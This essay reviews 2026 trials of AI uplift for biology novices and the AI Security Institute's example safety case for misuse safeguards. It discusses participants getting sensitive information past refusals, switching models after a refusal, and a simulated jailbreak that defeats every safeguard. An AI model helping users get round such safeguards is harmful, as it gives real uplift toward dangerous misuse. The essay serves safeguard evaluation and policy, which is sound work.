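Uplift is how much better people perform a task with an AI model than with other resources alone. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomised 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and language models. In the summer of 2025, the participants spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on five laboratory tasks, which used safe materials but modelled work that somebody could misuse. They had safety training and four hours of training in using language models, but no scientific instruction. Assessors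 didn't know which group the work came from.

The main outcome was completing all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6%). The risk ratio was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The models might therefore have cut the success rate by three quarters or more than doubled it.

The trial was too small because the tasks were harder than expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% with models and 19% without. At the success rate they saw in the internet group, they had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

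People with models did better on other measures. On one core task, 69% of them succeeded, compared with 55% of people without models, a difference that just missed statistical significance. They also tended to get further through the steps of each task. In a pooled analysis of the tasks, added after seeing the results, Hong and colleagues estimated that models make success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62). A modest benefit seems more likely than none, but the trial didn't establish one.

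The participants used models such as o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4, which are much weaker than those available now. Hong and colleagues advise against treating the results as a worst case. Many participants may also have used the models poorly. Forty percent of those with access to models never uploaded an image for analysis, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

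### A trial with test questions

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect on work done entirely at a computer. The study's 57 novices attempted questions and coding problems from eight biology benchmarks, with up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Ten of them had no scientific background and alternated between working with and without models. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds. Each of them worked either only with models or only without, and most did a single task.

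Zhang and colleagues report that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as the control group (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but this figure is an odds ratio. Accuracy itself rose from about 5% to a little over 17%, making it roughly three and a half times as high.

People with models did better on seven of the eight benchmarks. The exception was the longest task, where everyone received the most important research paper at the start, which probably left the models less to contribute. On three of the four benchmarks with expert scores, novices with models beat experts who had only the internet. But the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question, while novices had up to 90 minutes on several of these benchmarks.

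Other weaknesses could have affected the comparison with the control group. Participants knew which condition they were in, the ten who alternated between conditions didn't do so at random, and a few people found some of the questions online. These problems seem unlikely to explain such a large difference in accuracy.

A score on test questions is itself a surrogate for practical ability. Models more than tripled novices' accuracy in one trial but did not clearly help novices finish the laboratory work in the other. The two trials had different tasks and participants, so this is only weak evidence that test scores are a poor surrogate.

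### Whether either trial measures a safeguard

Neither trial had two arms that differed only in their safeguards, so neither measures how much a safeguard prevents.

In the laboratory trial, the safety classifiers were off for everyone who had models, though the models presumably still had their trained refusals. The trial therefore estimates how much models add without classifiers. The estimate was −1.4 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly −10 to 7. The formula for the share of added risk that a layer removes is useless here because this estimate is negative.

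The interval does provide a rough upper limit, because a classifier that only blocks answers can't remove more uplift than the models provide. For these novices, tasks and models, even a perfect classifier would probably have prevented no more than about 7 completions per 100 people.

The models in the other trial had at least some safeguards. When Zhang and colleagues ran four models on the longest task without human participants, two refused most or all of the prompts. But the paper doesn't specify which safeguards were active for the participants. Participants could also switch to another model if one refused.

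Zhang and colleagues report that 89.6% of participants with models had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the safeguards. They inferred this from short reflections that participants wrote after each task. A language model checked the reflections for complaints about refusals or safety filters, and the 89.6% are the participants whose reflections contained none. The suggested topics for the reflections included moments when the model was unhelpful or frustrating but did not include safeguards, so some people may have met refusals without writing about them. The percentages in this analysis match whole numbers out of 77, but the study had only 57 participants, so the 89.6% (69 of 77) probably counts some people more than once.

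Zhang and colleagues conclude that current safety techniques "hardly even mitigate" dangerous use. Their design can't support this, because nobody knows how well the participants would have done without safeguards. The trial does show that participants still got considerable uplift on these questions despite whatever safeguards were active, which is a good reason to want stronger ones.

A trial that compared the same model with and without a layer would need to be large. When planning their trial, Hong and colleagues assumed that 40.4% of people would succeed with the unguarded model and 18.8% without any model. Suppose those rates are right and the layer removes half of the difference. The usual formula then gives about 300 people with the layer and about 300 without it. Hong and colleagues had 153 people in total, each of whom could spend up to 156 hours in the laboratory.

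### The AI Security Institute's example safety case

Where no such trial exists, a developer can combine safeguard tests with a model of how attackers behave. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* describes how a hypothetical developer might do this. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents this example as a way to link safeguard test results to release decisions.

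The calculation concerns novices who spend more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. It needs these inputs:

| Input | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Number of attempts a year (*a*) | Experts |
| Average damage from a successful attempt (*D*) | Experts |
| How long people are willing to spend on an attempt | Experts |
| Chance of success after a given time with no AI assistant | Experts |
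| Chance of success after a given time with a helpful-only model | Experts, using tests of the model's capabilities |
| Number of harmful requests a novice would make per day (*Q*) | Experts, using tests of the model's capabilities |
| Time needed to get *r* requests past the safeguards, *E*(*r*) | Red-teaming |

Let *p*(*t*) be the chance that an attempt succeeds if somebody spends time *t* on it. The risk in each situation is:

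risk = *a* × *D* × the average of *p*(*t*) over the times people are willing to spend

Safeguards enter the calculation as a delay. Somebody who makes *r* requests to the helpful-only model needs *r*/*Q* days. With safeguards, the same person makes the same progress but needs *r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*) days:

*p* with safeguards, after *r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*) days = *p* with the helpful-only model, after *r*/*Q* days

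Some people will give up before they have spent that much additional time, so the delay reduces the number of successes.

For a simplified example, suppose there are 200 attempts a year, and everyone who spends the necessary time has a 10% chance of success.

| Situation | Days needed | People willing to spend that long | Successes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful-only model | 60 | 50% | 10 |
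| Model with trained refusals | 70 | 40% | 8 |
| Model with trained refusals and a safety layer | 100 | 20% | 4 |
| No AI assistant | 150 | 10% | 2 |

The safety case compares the guarded model with no assistant. The guarded model adds 2 successes a year. The developer multiplies this by the average damage and checks that the result is below a chosen threshold. This is an estimate of remaining risk, not of harm prevented. The published method doesn't include the row for trained refusals alone, but an evaluator could add it to estimate the layer's own effect, which here is to prevent 4 of 8 successes.

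The developer estimates the risk before release and keeps red-teaming afterwards, in case attackers discover new methods. If the estimate is heading above the threshold, the developer has a month to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access. In one simulation, somebody publishes a jailbreak that defeats every safeguard, and the risk takes three months to cross the threshold, so a month would be enough to respond. The paper acknowledges that this reasoning doesn't work for harms that need only a few requests or happen quickly.

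### The weakest assumptions

The paper lists six assumptions and says that some are false, although a developer can make all of them conservative. Two are especially doubtful when estimating prevented harm. The first is that the number of attempts is fixed, so safeguards deter nobody and a more capable model attracts no new attackers. The second is that people make the same requests in the same order as they would without safeguards, only more slowly, so nobody switches to another model after a refusal.

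Conservative assumptions don't solve this problem, because an assumption that overstates the added risk can also overstate how much harm the layer prevents. Suppose the developer assumes 200 attempts a year to be safe, but there are really 100. The estimate of added risk is then 2 successes a year instead of 1, which is a cautious error when arguing that the model is safe enough. But the estimate of successes that the layer prevents is also too high, at 4 instead of 2.

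Another weakness is the reliance on expert judgement. In a forecasting study that accompanied the laboratory trial, experts and skilled forecasters predicted that 27% of novices with models and 12% of those without would complete the core tasks. The actual rates were 5.2% and 6.6%. Errors this large could easily outweigh any precision in the red-teaming results. The paper calls its calculation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, but argues that an uncertain model is generally more helpful than none. That seems right for comparing safeguards or finding which inputs matter most, but it is a much less convincing reason to trust a particular estimate of risk.

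### When the final harm is too rare to count

When the final harm is very rare, there is a good case for measuring only harmful answers. Suppose there would be one catastrophic attack every 20 years without a layer. Even if the layer prevented every attack, by the rule of three it would take 60 years without one to rule out, with 95% confidence, that the layer had made no difference. By then, the model and the layer would be long obsolete. In *When Can Intermediate Outcomes Be Used as Surrogate Outcomes?*, DeMets, Psaty and Fleming write that the resources needed for trials of final outcomes are a powerful incentive to look for smaller, shorter and cheaper designs. Waiting to see whether catastrophic attacks happen would also be indefensible.

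Harmful answers may also be a better surrogate than extra heartbeats were. A model can help someone do harm only through its answers, because nobody can use instructions they never received. By contrast, a patient can die of heart disease whether or not a drug suppresses the extra beats.

But this argument covers only harm done with that one model's help. A layer can also increase harm in other ways. It may block security researchers who would have fixed a weakness, or drive attackers from a service that logs their requests to a downloaded model that nobody monitors. It may also make a developer overconfident. If a 95% reduction in harm persuades the developer to release a new model that, unguarded, would do 30 times as much harm as the old one, the new model with the layer will still do 1.5 times as much harm as the old one did without it. Counting harmful answers per attempt would miss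 all these effects.

Manyara and colleagues recommend that trials state when their main outcome is a surrogate, explain why they chose it, and consider measuring the final outcome as well. For common harms such as fraud or sexualised images, operators could follow this advice by tracking victims' reports alongside harmful answers. For rare catastrophes, they could measure how long novices take to get past the safeguards and how often novices complete a safe version of the task. These measures are still surrogates, but they come later in the chain than a blocked request and reflect at least some of the ways people respond to a layer.
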